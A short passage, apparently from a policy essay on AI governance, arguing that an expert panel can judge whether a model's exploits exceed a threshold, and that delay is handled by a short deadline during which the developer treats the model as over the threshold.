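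Part of this objection applies to a panel on thresholds, because its members would face the same pressure. But their task would be easier, because whether a model's exploits count as "many" is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe, and the panel could compare each case with earlier ones. Delay is a bigger practical problem, since a developer could train or even release a model while the panel was arguing. The simplest solution is to give the panel a short deadline and require the developer to treat the model as over the threshold until the panel decides.
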